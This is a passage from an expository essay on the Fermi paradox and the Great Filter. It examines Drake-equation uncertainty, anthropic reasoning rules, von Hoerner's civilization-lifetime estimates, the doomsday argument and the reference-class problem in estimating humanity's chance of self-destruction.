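A weaker version of premise 1 wouldn't explain why we see no aliens. Suppose the Galaxy has had a billion worlds with life, and 99 percent stayed microbial while the other ten million produced intelligent species. If 99 percent of those species destroyed themselves, 100,000 survived. Both premises would be true in the ordinary sense of "most", but we would still need to explain why we see none of the 100,000 survivors.

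### The trouble with multiplying best guesses

*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) lists the reasons people expect life to be common and find the silence surprising. Planets are common, physics and chemistry work the same way everywhere, life appeared early on Earth, and the universe is very large and very old. But the list doesn't include the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. If that chance is one in 10³⁰, there is almost certainly no life beyond Earth, even in a universe with 10²² stars.

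People who use the Drake equation usually make a best guess for each unknown factor and multiply the guesses. Sandberg and colleagues think this habit creates most of the paradox. In their toy example, nine factors determine the chance that a star has a civilization. Each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the nine guesses gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

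A computer can instead draw each factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times. The galaxy is then empty in 21 percent of the results. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies raises it. A galaxy comes out empty when enough of the factors are low, which is not especially unlikely, but a calculation that uses only the best guess for each factor does not show this possibility.

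Sandberg and colleagues did the same with the real Drake equation. They first combined published guesses for each factor at random, then repeated the exercise with ranges they chose themselves, including an enormous one for the origin of life. With their own ranges, the average number of civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but half the draws give an expected number below 0.32.

They also calculated how much different kinds of silence should change the result:

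| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, combined at random | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges, before counting the silence | 52% | 38% |
| After finding no signals from nearby stars | 53–57% | 39–42% |
| After finding no galaxy whose starlight is mostly in use | 66% | 54% |
| If nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

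The failure to find radio signals makes very little difference, while the absence of settlement makes a large one. However, the result in the settlement row depends on the assumption that civilizations spread.

The more important result for the pessimistic argument is that the silence lowers estimates of how often life begins more than estimates of L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable. The middle estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the middle estimate of L falls from a million years to no less than about 450,000. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mostly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

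This happens because evidence changes the most uncertain factor most. Their range for L covers eight powers of ten, while their range for the origin of life covers about 200 powers of ten, partly because of calculations about how many arrangements of molecules would have to be tried at random. If that range is too wide, their estimate of the chance that we are alone is too high. But they calculate that the conclusion about extinction holds unless uncertainty about the early steps shrinks to less than about seven powers of ten, or the chance of becoming detectable is far more uncertain than they assumed.

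### Why microbes on Mars might be bad news

Finding a second origin of life would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the first of those early steps. For a similar reason, Bostrom (2008) hoped in *Where Are They?* that probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has probably begun millions of times across the Galaxy. The Great Filter would then have to be at a later step, which makes it more likely to lie ahead of us.

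Finding alien microbes would remove only the beginning of the early filter, by showing that the first steps in Hanson's list, self-reproducing molecules and simple cells, are fairly easy to get. It would not show whether the same is true of complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies or tool-using animals. Bostrom considers complex cells an excellent candidate for the filter, partly because they took about 1.8 billion years to appear after simple cells.

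Suppose the filter is equally likely to lie before simple cells, between simple and complex cells, between complex cells and humanity's present stage, or in the future. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter lies in the future from 25 to 33 percent. Finding fossils of complex cells there would rule out the second as well and raise the chance to 50 percent. A fossil of something like a fish, which Bostrom writes would be "a crushing blow," would also rule out most of the third.

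The microbes would be less alarming to someone who already believed premise 1, since Ward and Brownlee expected simple life to be common and placed the barriers at later steps, which humanity has already passed. Bostrom's list of catastrophes also includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would stop a species from spreading without killing it.

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested Bostrom's reasoning mathematically. They let *r* be the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, *s* the chance that simple life leads to a civilization like ours, and *q* the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. With N suitable planets, the chance of seeing no such supercivilization and also finding simple life on one particular planet is

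(1 − r × s × q)^N × r

The first part favours small values of all three, and the second favours a large *r*. If *r* is large, *s* or *q* has to be smaller to explain why we see no aliens. Verendel and Häggström tried two sets of starting assumptions in which the three chances were independent. In both, finding life lowered the expected value of *q*, as Bostrom had predicted.

In their third set, the three chances were always equal, reflecting the idea that complexity might generally arise easily in a universe or generally be rare. Finding microbes would then suggest that it arises easily, so the discovery *raised* the expected value of *q*.

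With 10²² planets, however, the expected value of *q* in this case rises only from about one in 5 billion to about one in 43 million, so humanity's chance of becoming a supercivilization remains tiny. Verendel and Häggström consider the assumption too extreme. They use it to show that Bostrom's conclusion depends on prior assumptions, and they call all results of this kind highly tentative because there isn't enough data to outweigh those assumptions.

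### Loud and quiet aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) classifies civilizations as loud if they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. All others are quiet, including both a species that destroys itself on its home planet and one that lives there peacefully for a million years.

The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. If evolution has to pass several hard steps, most intelligent life should appear late, on planets around small stars that last far longer than the Sun. If such planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1 percent of intelligent species. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we are early because loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, and a species like ours can appear only in a region they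 haven't reached.

The model has three inputs:

- The number of hard steps determines how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time. The chance grows as time to the power *n*, and Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for *n*, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- Humanity's own date sets how often loud civilizations appear, on the assumption that it is a typical date for one to begin.
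- The empty sky sets the speed of expansion. If loud civilizations spread at less than about a third of the speed of light, we would probably see huge altered regions. If they spread almost as fast as light, they arrive soon after the first sight of them, so most places from which anyone could see them already belong to them.

Hanson and colleagues estimate from these inputs that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. On this account, the sky looks empty even though loud civilizations are spreading through the universe.

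The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. Let *R* be the number of quiet civilizations for each one that becomes loud. With the middle value of *n* and expansion close to the speed of light, *R* must be above 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our Galaxy. *R* must be above 10 million for us to expect one to be active now, even if each lasts a million years.

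This means premise 3 could be true without explaining the silence around us. Suppose 99 percent of civilizations destroy themselves and the remaining 1 percent become loud. Then *R* is about 100, and the expected number of other civilizations in our Galaxy's whole history is roughly 100/10,000, or 0.01. Self-destruction would be the usual fate of intelligent life, as premise 3 says, but the Galaxy would be quiet because no other civilization had ever lived in it.

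On the other hand, finding the ruins of even one alien civilization nearby would be a bad sign. It would suggest that *R* is very large and that humanity's chance of ever becoming loud is perhaps one in 10,000 or less.

The case for loud civilizations is based on humanity's date, so it depends on the claim that we are early. Mills and colleagues dispute the hard steps that make us look early, and planets around small stars may not stay habitable for long. If either doubt is justified, there may be no early arrival for loud civilizations to explain.

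### The reports of June 2026

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends Hart and Tipler's calculation from one galaxy to the whole universe. It contains no new observations, but in June 2026 several news sites covering it reported that the cosmic silence had become much worse. Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, called the numbers "not encouraging". The Polish site Spider's Web went further in *Kosmiczna cisza gorsza, niż myśleliśmy. Pokazali przerażające wnioski* (2026), saying that the mathematics suggests we are completely alone.

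Kipping imagines that now and then a galaxy launches an "infection", such as a swarm of self-replicating probes, which spreads in all directions for ever and makes each galaxy it reaches unable to produce observers like us. The share of galaxies infected by now is

f = 1 − e^(−k × λ)

where λ is the rate at which a typical galaxy launches infections. The number *k* depends on how fast they travel, when the first could have started, and how much the expansion of the universe slows them down. Very few launches are enough to fill half the universe:

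| Speed | Earliest launch, after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | One per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per billion galaxies |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for intelligence to evolve, as it did on Earth. Because the formula is exponential, reaching 99.9 percent full takes only about ten times as many launches as reaching half full.

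This result limits the number of probe launches, which is the number of civilizations multiplied by the chance that each one launches an infection, so it doesn't show that we are alone. If galaxies had produced a thousand civilizations each on average, the limit of one launch per million galaxies would mean that fewer than one civilization in a billion had launched. Nearly all of them would have had to hold back or die early, and the calculation can't distinguish either possibility from an absence of civilizations. It therefore doesn't help us choose between premises 1 and 3.

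The limit depends on an assumption about how to reason from our own existence. Kipping's only evidence is that nothing has infected our region. But in his model, observers like us never arise in infected regions, so everyone who does the calculation will find their own region uninfected, even if 99.9 percent of the universe is infected. Kipping discusses this objection and acknowledges that philosophers don't agree on how to deal with it.

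### Whether our existence favours a late filter

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about such cases. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some group. The self-indication assumption is that you should give more weight to possible worlds with more observers in your position. Under this second rule, if one theory implies a thousand times as many people in your situation as another, you multiply its odds by a thousand.

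Kipping finds that, under the first rule, we can infer little about how full the universe is from the fact that our region is clear. Under the second, the best guess is that infections have filled around 63 percent of it, because few launches would mean few civilizations to begin with, and many would leave no room for new ones.

In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) used the self-indication assumption to argue that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. The assumption favours a small early filter, because that would let many species reach our stage. If the early filter is small, the late filter must be large to explain why we see no aliens.

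The assumption can greatly change the probabilities of the three hypotheses. If species at our stage are a million times more numerous when intelligence is common, it multiplies the probabilities of the second and third hypotheses by a million before rescaling. The probability of self-destruction then rises from 48 to 91 percent and that of long-lived intelligence from 5 to 9 percent, while the probability that life rarely gets past microbes falls to less than one in a million. If Grace is right, we can choose between premises 1 and 3 after all, and should choose premise 3.

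Critics object first to the rule itself. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, recalls Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people feel that this reasoning is wrong, and Grace's argument depends on it too. But *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who adopts a rival view must accept a different argument for doom, along with some even stranger conclusions.

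Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, but he later objected in *sia wont doom you* that the result depends on which worlds one considers. His example has four equally likely worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations as the other. The self-indication assumption makes the larger world in each pair twice as likely as the smaller one, so the chance of a late filter stays at one half. Grace replied that the example works only because he made the larger early-filter world bigger in every way, and that among worlds of the same size, a late filter still means more people at our stage. Armstrong expected the argument to survive in a weak form that slightly raises the chance of doom.

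Xu, who based his essay on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts the rule for the sake of argument but uses it to challenge Grace's conclusion. A civilization that filled many galaxies could run computer simulations of people in our position. There would then be perhaps a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as there would be if civilizations were common but never expanded. The rule would therefore strongly favour worlds where some civilizations *do* expand. It would imply that we are probably living in a simulation, and would no longer provide much evidence about a late filter for everyone else.

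Even if Grace's argument succeeds, the late filter might not be deadly. In an example from S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord, which Xu quotes, someone hears two equally convincing lectures, one implying that civilizations can expand at 10 percent of the speed of light and the other at 90 percent. Slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many young civilizations, so the self-indication assumption makes the listener 99.9 percent sure that expansion is slow. The assumption raises the probability of anything that keeps civilizations from crowding one another out, whether that is war or slow spaceships.

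In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) later examined three such rules. She argues that all three imply that extinction is more likely than people otherwise think, although at most one can be correct. In her summary, *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she explains that the self-sampling assumption gives different results in some cases, depending on whom one counts in the group of observers.

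The choice of rule also matters a great deal in *Where is everybody?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's AI model Claude carried out for Ethan Mollick. Claude combined a statistical model with 22 studies of public data and put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, with nobody on the way from another galaxy, at 73 percent. It reached that figure without drawing any conclusion from the fact that we exist. When Claude reasoned as if it were one person picked at random from every civilization, the chance fell to 54 percent, a bigger change than any other single assumption made. With the assumptions behind other well-known views, the answer ranged from 13 to 94 percent.

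## Estimating a base rate from one unfinished case

According to premise 5, humanity should expect one of the usual ends of intelligent life. A forecast based on this premise needs a number for "usual", and we can't get one from the silence of the sky. In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner proposed his own numbers in a paper in *Science*. That paper is the closest precursor to the pessimistic argument.

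Von Hoerner thought that two motives drive technology, a struggle for domination and a desire for an easy life. According to Time magazine, he expected that in many cases the struggle would end in scientific warfare, or the easy life would lead to physical or mental degeneration. Some civilizations would destroy themselves completely, while others would kill off only the higher forms of life, and a new civilization could later evolve from what was left. He thought humanity's best hope was to listen for radioed advice from a civilization that had survived these dangers.

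### Von Hoerner's table

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in *Summa Technologiae*, reports that von Hoerner gave self-destruction a 65 percent chance and all other endings 35 percent, and that he put the average life of a civilization at 6,500 years. The full breakdown, as later writers usually quote it, is:

| Ending | Probability | Lifetime | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life destroyed | 5% | 100 years | 5 years |
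| Higher life destroyed | 60% | 30 years | 18 years |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 years | 4,500 years |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 years | 2,000 years |
| Total | 100% | | 6,523 years |

These figures match both of Lem's totals. They also come close to the 12,000 years he reports as the most probable age of the first civilization we contact. We are more likely to contact long-lived civilizations because they exist for longer. If we weight each lifetime by its share of the total time, the average is about 23,800 years. A civilization contacted at a random moment would typically be about halfway through its lifetime, at 11,900 years old.

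Civilizations that destroy themselves make up 65 percent of the total but contribute only 23 years to the average lifetime of 6,523 years, so the average is nearly useless for checking the claim about destruction. If these civilizations lasted ten times as long, the average would rise by only 207 years, whereas doubling the lifetime of the degenerate ones would add 4,500.

Every entry in the table is a guess. Lem calls the probabilities "arbitrarily chosen", and he also explains why astronomers of the time favoured short lifetimes. They assumed that about a billion planets in the Galaxy could produce life. If civilizations on all of them lasted as long as their stars, the nearest would be less than ten light-years away and we should have heard from it. The astronomers therefore shortened the lifetimes until the neighbours were about a thousand light-years apart. A lifetime estimated in this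 way depends on the assumption that life is common. (A recent paper that also starts from the silence, *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2026), emphasizes that its results are upper limits, not predictions.)

The table also fits the modern argument less well than its reputation as a forerunner suggests. It leaves out AI, so merger and rule by machines both get zero percent. One of its outcomes is loss of interest in technology, but a species that lost interest might go on living under its own control, an outcome the pessimistic argument omits. Von Hoerner gave 15 percent to degeneration, partly because he feared that medicine would let harmful mutations build up over thousands of years. Someone drawing up the list today would probably drop degeneration and add AI. Lem recognized this weakness early, accusing von Hoerner of dressing up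 the anxieties of his own time "in the masks of cosmic universality."

Lem also objected, more specifically, that the danger of 1961 came from an accident of history. He imagined that if Nazi Germany had gotten the atomic bomb first, several wars might have followed and left humanity decimated but united. Instead, two hostile blocs emerged at about the same time, each able to destroy the other. Lem saw no reason why other planets should usually produce two equal rivals instead of one dominant power, and a war of mutual destruction can't happen where there is only one.

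### Other guesses

Carl Sagan was more hopeful. In 1963 he used Drake's method to estimate that the Galaxy had about a million advanced civilizations. In a 1966 book quoted in daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*, he and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii described two extremes, in which a civilization either destroys itself within a century or learns to live with its powers and may then last far longer than 100 million years.

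The average then depends almost entirely on how many civilizations pass the test. If 99 percent last a hundred years and 1 percent last a billion, the average is about 10 million years, some 1,500 times von Hoerner's figure, even though self-destruction is more common in this example than he thought. Someone can therefore expect the typical civilization to die early and still expect a long average lifetime. Neither expectation is based on any observed civilization.

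Computer models have not removed the need to guess how often intelligent life annihilates itself. In 2021 Xiang Cai and colleagues simulated the rise of intelligent life across the Galaxy. They varied how readily life begins, how long evolution takes and how likely intelligent life is to annihilate itself, and found that the likelihood of annihilation had the most influence on how many intelligent species there are and how old they get. But they had to assume that likelihood to run the model, so their result shows why it matters without helping to estimate it.

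### What one case can show

Twelve years after his table, von Hoerner wrote in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973) that nothing is wrong in principle with doing statistics on a single case. He noted that one case gives an estimate of the average but not of the error.

The usual formula for the variance of a group, which measures how much its members differ, shows why:

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

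The xᵢ are the observed values, x̄ is their average and n is the number of observations. With one observation, the average equals that observation, so the numerator and the denominator, n − 1, are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. A traveller who has met one adult from a country, who is 160 centimetres tall, can guess that the average height there is 160 but can't tell whether the others range from 155 to 165 or from 100 to 220.

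Von Hoerner used planets as his example. The Sun was the only star near enough for astronomers of his day to check for planets, and they counted nine. The best guess was therefore that most stars have planets, which turned out to be right. He pointed out that he couldn't have said how wrong the guess might be, and that it was also biased, since nobody can ask the question on a planet that doesn't exist. In a 1979 interview, Gearhart's *FORUM*, he extended the rule to life and intelligence. He said that we should assume we are average, since no other guess is more likely to be correct, but that we can't tell how far off it might be.

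For the lifetime of a civilization he had less than one case. In the 1973 paper he used 100,000 years, about 15 times his earlier average, and called it "just a free guess", made without even a single example to estimate from. This did little harm to his own calculation, which was about how far away the nearest technical civilization might be:

D = 15 light-years × (T / L)^(1/3)

T is the time since intelligence first appeared, which he took as 5 billion years, and L is the lifetime. This gives a D of roughly 500 light-years. Because of the cube root, D would rise only to about 5,000 light-years if his L were a thousand times too high. Astronomers planning a radio search can tolerate that error. A forecast of how intelligent species end has no cube root to shrink an error in the guess, so the error carries over in full.

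### Generalizing a forecast

Humanity's history hasn't ended, so anyone using it as a sample has to forecast the ending and then apply that forecast to other civilizations. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) did this with overpopulation, self-destruction and genetic degeneration. He expected these three crises to arise so naturally that emerging civilizations in general would probably face them.

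Overpopulation was the crisis with the best data. In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by a fixed percentage each year. Von Hoerner found that over the past 2,000 years the percentage itself had risen in proportion to the population, which gives

N = 1 / (a × (t∞ − t))

where N is the number of people, t is the date and a is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and N becomes infinite at the date t∞. His figures put that date in 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had already worked out a particular day, Friday 13 November 2026. Von Hoerner did not expect an infinite number of people, of course, but he did seriously predict that something drastic would happen within a few decades, and he saw no sign of the growth slowing down.

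Population growth slowed soon afterwards. His formula predicted about 20 billion people in 2016, but there were about 7.5 billion. The figure for 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and researchers who now worry that population trends could lead to extinction, such as Dougan, are concerned about too few births. So a trend based on 2,000 years of data failed on Earth, the only planet where anyone could check it, within half a century of when he extended it to the rest of the Galaxy.

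The Soviet astronomer S. A. Kaplan (1971), in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, had warned against this kind of reasoning. He wrote that an extrapolation holds for at most about as long as the period it is based on, and usually for much less. People have had technology for a tiny fraction of the time a civilization might last. Kaplan noted that the same method predicted infinite scientific information by about 1980. A later chapter concludes that science can't offer even a rough estimate of how long a typical technological era lasts.

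### No known endings

Censored cases are common in medicine. Suppose a trial follows 100 patients for five years, and 40 die while 60 are still alive when it stops. The 60 are censored, because nobody knows when they will die. Their five years of survival are still useful, since statisticians can combine them with the deaths of the other 40. But if the trial had only one patient, who was still alive, it would contain no deaths. Dividing deaths by years of observation would then give a death rate of zero, even though the patient will eventually die.

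Humanity is in that patient's position, so the number of intelligent species whose ending we know is zero. A simple rule shows what this does to a base rate. Suppose there are k possible outcomes and we start by treating them all alike. After we have seen n species end, m of them by annihilation, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is annihilated is

(m + 1) / (n + k)

With no endings observed, m and n are both zero and the estimate is 1/k. It is one third if the possible outcomes are annihilation, merger and rule by AI. Adding long survival under the species' own control lowers it to one quarter, and then splitting rule by AI into extermination, forced rule and willing handover lowers it to one sixth. The estimate changes only because the list gets longer, without any new evidence about the universe.

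The combined total for the three gloomy ends is just as easy to change. It is 100 percent on the list of three and 75 percent on the list of four, and the 75 percent falls to 50 percent for someone who thinks a species survives a merger.

Finished cases would soon make the list of outcomes matter less, and we would learn more from the first one than from further argument about the list. If we knew of a single species that had annihilated itself, the estimated chance of annihilation would be 50 percent with three outcomes on the list and 40 percent with four. If we knew how ten species had ended, seven of them by annihilation, it would be 62 percent with three outcomes and 57 percent with four.

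### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

Humanity's survival so far does contain a little information about how large the danger has been. In October 1969 Daniel Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, told a meeting in Brussels that mankind might have less than an even chance of lasting until 1980. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Mankind's Survival Prospects*, he mentioned that the physicist Leo Szilard had estimated mankind's half-life at between 10 and 20 years. That means an even chance of being gone after each such period. People have now lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, since 1945, so we can work out how surprising this would be at various levels of danger:

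| Assumed danger of extinction | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|
| Half-life of 10 years | 0.4% |
| Half-life of 20 years | 6% |
| 1 percent a year | 44% |
| 0.1 percent a year | 92% |

Survival is strong evidence against Szilard's shorter half-life, under which it was about 250 times less likely than under a danger of 0.1 percent a year. But it is only weak evidence for choosing between the last two rows, 1 percent and 0.1 percent a year. Someone who thought them equally likely in 1945 should now give 68 percent to the lower danger and 32 percent to the higher one. The difference between these two dangers matters greatly in the long run, because at a constant 1 percent a year a species has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

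The observation selection effect weakens even this. In a thousand worlds with a half-life of 10 years, about four would still be inhabited after 81 years. The people on those four would see the same record of survival that we do, and might take it as proof that the danger had been small. How much to discount the evidence for this reason depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Survival is still some evidence, because people were already alive in 1945 and could have written down what they expected.

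The record of nuclear *war* suffers less from this problem, because most such wars would leave survivors to record them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1973, von Hoerner supposed that weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years and that each changeover might carry a 10 percent chance of war. On those figures, war becomes more likely than not after 46 years, which takes us to 2019. There was no such war, but there was still a 45 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one, so he could easily have been right about the risk.

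### Assuming that humanity is typical

People who lack a sample often use the mediocrity principle, the assumption that our own case is typical. It has worked well in astronomy, where the Earth turned out not to be at the centre of the universe and the Sun to be an ordinary star in an ordinary part of an ordinary galaxy.

We know that the Sun is ordinary because we can compare it with billions of other stars. In the interview, von Hoerner was confident that the Sun is average but called the claim that the Earth is average "theoretical". We have no other civilizations to compare with ours. The silence may be a sign that we are not typical, so Ćirković calls Fermi's question a possible "last challenge" for the principle.

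A civilization can also be typical in one way and odd in another. Lem reports that, on von Hoerner's figures, the first civilization we contacted would have only a 0.5 percent chance of being at our stage of development. If those figures were right, humanity was an average product of an average star but extraordinarily young.

More importantly, the principle only lets us generalize from what we already know about ourselves. If humans are typical, then intelligent species typically have language, quarrels and weapons. It doesn't follow that they typically annihilate themselves, because we don't know whether humans will.

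In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a way to get a forecast from typicality without knowing the ending. Suppose we are looking at something at no special moment in its existence. There is then a 95 percent chance that we are in the middle 95 percent of its life, with between 2.5 and 97.5 percent of it already over. If 97.5 percent is over, the remaining time is 1/39 of the past, and if only 2.5 percent is over, it is 39 times the past. So, with 95 percent confidence,

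past / 39 < future < past × 39

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so it should last for between another 7,700 years and another 12 million. But we could equally apply the rule to the age of radio, which is about a century old, and then the range is from about two and a half years to 3,900. The two ranges don't even overlap, and the rule doesn't say whether to count from the first humans or the first transmitter. (They could both be right if people outlive radio.)

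Gott's rule is meant for cases where we know only how old something is. It gives a one-month-old baby an even chance of dying before the age of two months. We would ignore that estimate because we know how long babies usually live, and we know a good deal about humanity too. The rule also estimates only how long a species lasts, not how it ends. If *Homo sapiens* ended in 12,000 years, the cause could be a massacre or a gradual merger with machines.

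The doomsday argument uses numbers of people instead of time. Brandon Carter, who also devised the hard-steps model, proposed it in 1983, as Discover's *How the World Ends* (2023) recounts. If humanity survives and spreads through the Galaxy, trillions of people may eventually live, and it would be an odd coincidence for us to be among the very earliest.

Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with equal probability. Someone picked at random from everyone who ever lives has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, and a one in 2,000 chance if it is large. Since we are among them, the small total becomes a thousand times more likely than the large one, and its probability rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

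This uses the self-sampling assumption. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers, the large total starts out a thousand times as likely as the small one because it includes a thousand times as many people. The two factors cancel, and the probability returns to 50 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute.

Even a sound doomsday argument would not favour annihilation over the other endings. It predicts that births of "people" will stop fairly soon, and they would stop if the species destroyed itself, stopped having children or replaced itself with machines. If artificial minds count as people, a merger wouldn't stop the births.

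### Extinct species and fallen societies

Other writers look for real endings on Earth. Discover points out that 99 percent of the species that have ever existed are now extinct, and that our hominid ancestors are all among them. This sample is huge, and at first it seems to provide the kind of base rate that premise 5 needs.

Nearly every species goes extinct given enough time, so the share that has gone extinct is a very poor measure of the danger in a particular period. If a typical species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in any one century is about one in 10,000. The species in this sample also had no nuclear weapons or computers, so none of them was destroyed by advanced technology or survived with it.

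Some extinct hominid species were our ancestors. If a species that evolves into another counts as extinct, the 99 percent includes species that left successors as well as those that left none, which is the same ambiguity that affects merger.

Lem used extinct species to argue for the opposite conclusion. Far more species have died out than survive today, but each survivor gave rise to many new ones, and their descendants fill the Earth. He imagined a billion civilizations, of which all but a thousand might be short-lived. The remaining thousand could develop for hundreds of millions of years and branch out in the same way. Most of the civilized life in the Galaxy would then belong to these long-lived civilizations, even though civilizations normally died early.

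Fallen human societies seem more relevant, since they at least had governments and wars. Their average lifespan was roughly 340 years, but *societal collapse* (2023) gives a range from 14 years for China's Qin dynasty to 1,150 for the Kushite Kingdom in northeast Africa. Some writers have used such averages to estimate L in the Drake equation.

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has criticized this use of human history, and the list itself shows some of the problems. Its "lifespans" measure different things, since a dynasty is a family in power, an empire is a territory, and the Olmecs are a culture that archaeologists recognize by its remains. China went on under new rulers after the Qin dynasty fell, so counting Chinese civilization as the unit would give a lifespan of thousands of years instead of 14. None of the societies on the list could send a radio signal, so L was zero for each of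 them, however long they lasted. The list also contains no cases of extinction, because the people outlived each collapse.

Historians might still hope to learn how risk changes with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* borrows three patterns from ecology:

- Most humans live to a fairly old age, after which the death rate climbs quickly.
- House sparrows face much the same risk at every age.
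- Clams mostly die very young, but the few that get through this stage have good prospects.

A statistical analysis by Samuel Arbesman, which *societal collapse* summarizes, suggests that empires are like sparrows, because they seem equally likely to collapse at any age. If young technological species are like clams, humanity is in the most danger now, but if they are like individual humans, the greatest danger is far off. There is no particular reason to think that they are like empires.

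### Which class humanity belongs to

All these substitutes run into the reference class problem, the difficulty of choosing between classes that have different rates. For someone opening a restaurant, the problem is manageable. The owner can compare thousands of restaurants, find out which features affect survival and choose a class accordingly. The classes available for humanity look like this:

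| Reference class | Known members | Known endings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species on Earth | Billions, mostly inferred | About 99% extinct | No advanced technology |
| Past human societies | Dozens in the lists | Nearly all ended | The people survived |
| Species with radio | 1 | 0 | No ending to count |
| Species with nuclear weapons and AI | 1 | 0 | No ending to count |

The large reference classes include many cases that have ended, but their members differ from humanity in the respects that premises 3 and 4 are about. Any class whose members all resemble humanity in those respects contains only humanity. The lack of a class in between makes the problem much worse here than in ordinary forecasting.

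Premise 5 uses the class of intelligent species, which also has unclear boundaries, so a person who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the definition. If the class includes every species as clever as an early human, then Neanderthals belong to it, and perhaps several other extinct relatives of ours. Someone could then claim that most intelligent species on Earth have died out, but those extinct species never had the technology that premise 3 requires. If the class includes only species with technology like ours, it excludes them and the count of endings returns to zero.

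Discovering aliens would help only if we learned how their histories ended. A radio signal from a living civilization would be one more censored case. Ruins would be better evidence, but they would be a biased sample because they are easier to find than a species that left its planet in good order. Archaeologists would also have to work out whether the builders had died, moved away or become something else.

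### If we knew the rate

Suppose we had a complete catalogue of 1,000 species that built nuclear weapons, and 600 of them had annihilated themselves. The catalogue would provide the base rate for Premise 5, and a person who knew nothing else about humanity should put humanity's chance of annihilation at 60 percent.

But we also know that humanity has survived its first 81 years with the weapons. Suppose 480 of the 600 species destroyed themselves within that time, while the 400 that were never annihilated all lasted longer. Humanity should then be compared only with those 400 and the 120 that destroyed themselves later, so its chance of annihilation is 120/520, or 23 percent.

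One more relevant fact could easily change the chance again. If humanity had a feature three times as common among the later casualties as among the 400, the chance would rise to 47 percent. If the feature were three times as common among the 400, the chance would fall to 9 percent. There would be many such features to look up, including how many governments have the weapons, whether the weapons could survive a surprise attack, how cheaply a small group could make a deadly disease and how reliably the species can train its AI to do what it intends. People can study all of these on Earth without a catalogue.

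A known rate would still be useful. If 990 of the 1,000 species had annihilated themselves, evidence about humanity would have to favour survival by 99 to 1 to make the chances even, so we would have good reason to be very suspicious of a comforting analysis of our prospects. Much weaker evidence could outweigh a more moderate rate.

The reason for the 60 percent rate would also matter. Every species might run about the same risk, in which case humanity's chance of destroying itself would be 60 percent whatever humanity was like. Or 60 percent of species might be of a kind that always destroys itself, and the rest of a kind that never does. The catalogue's total would be the same, but humanity's real chance would be either 0 or 100 percent, and the only way to find out which would be to look closely at humanity.
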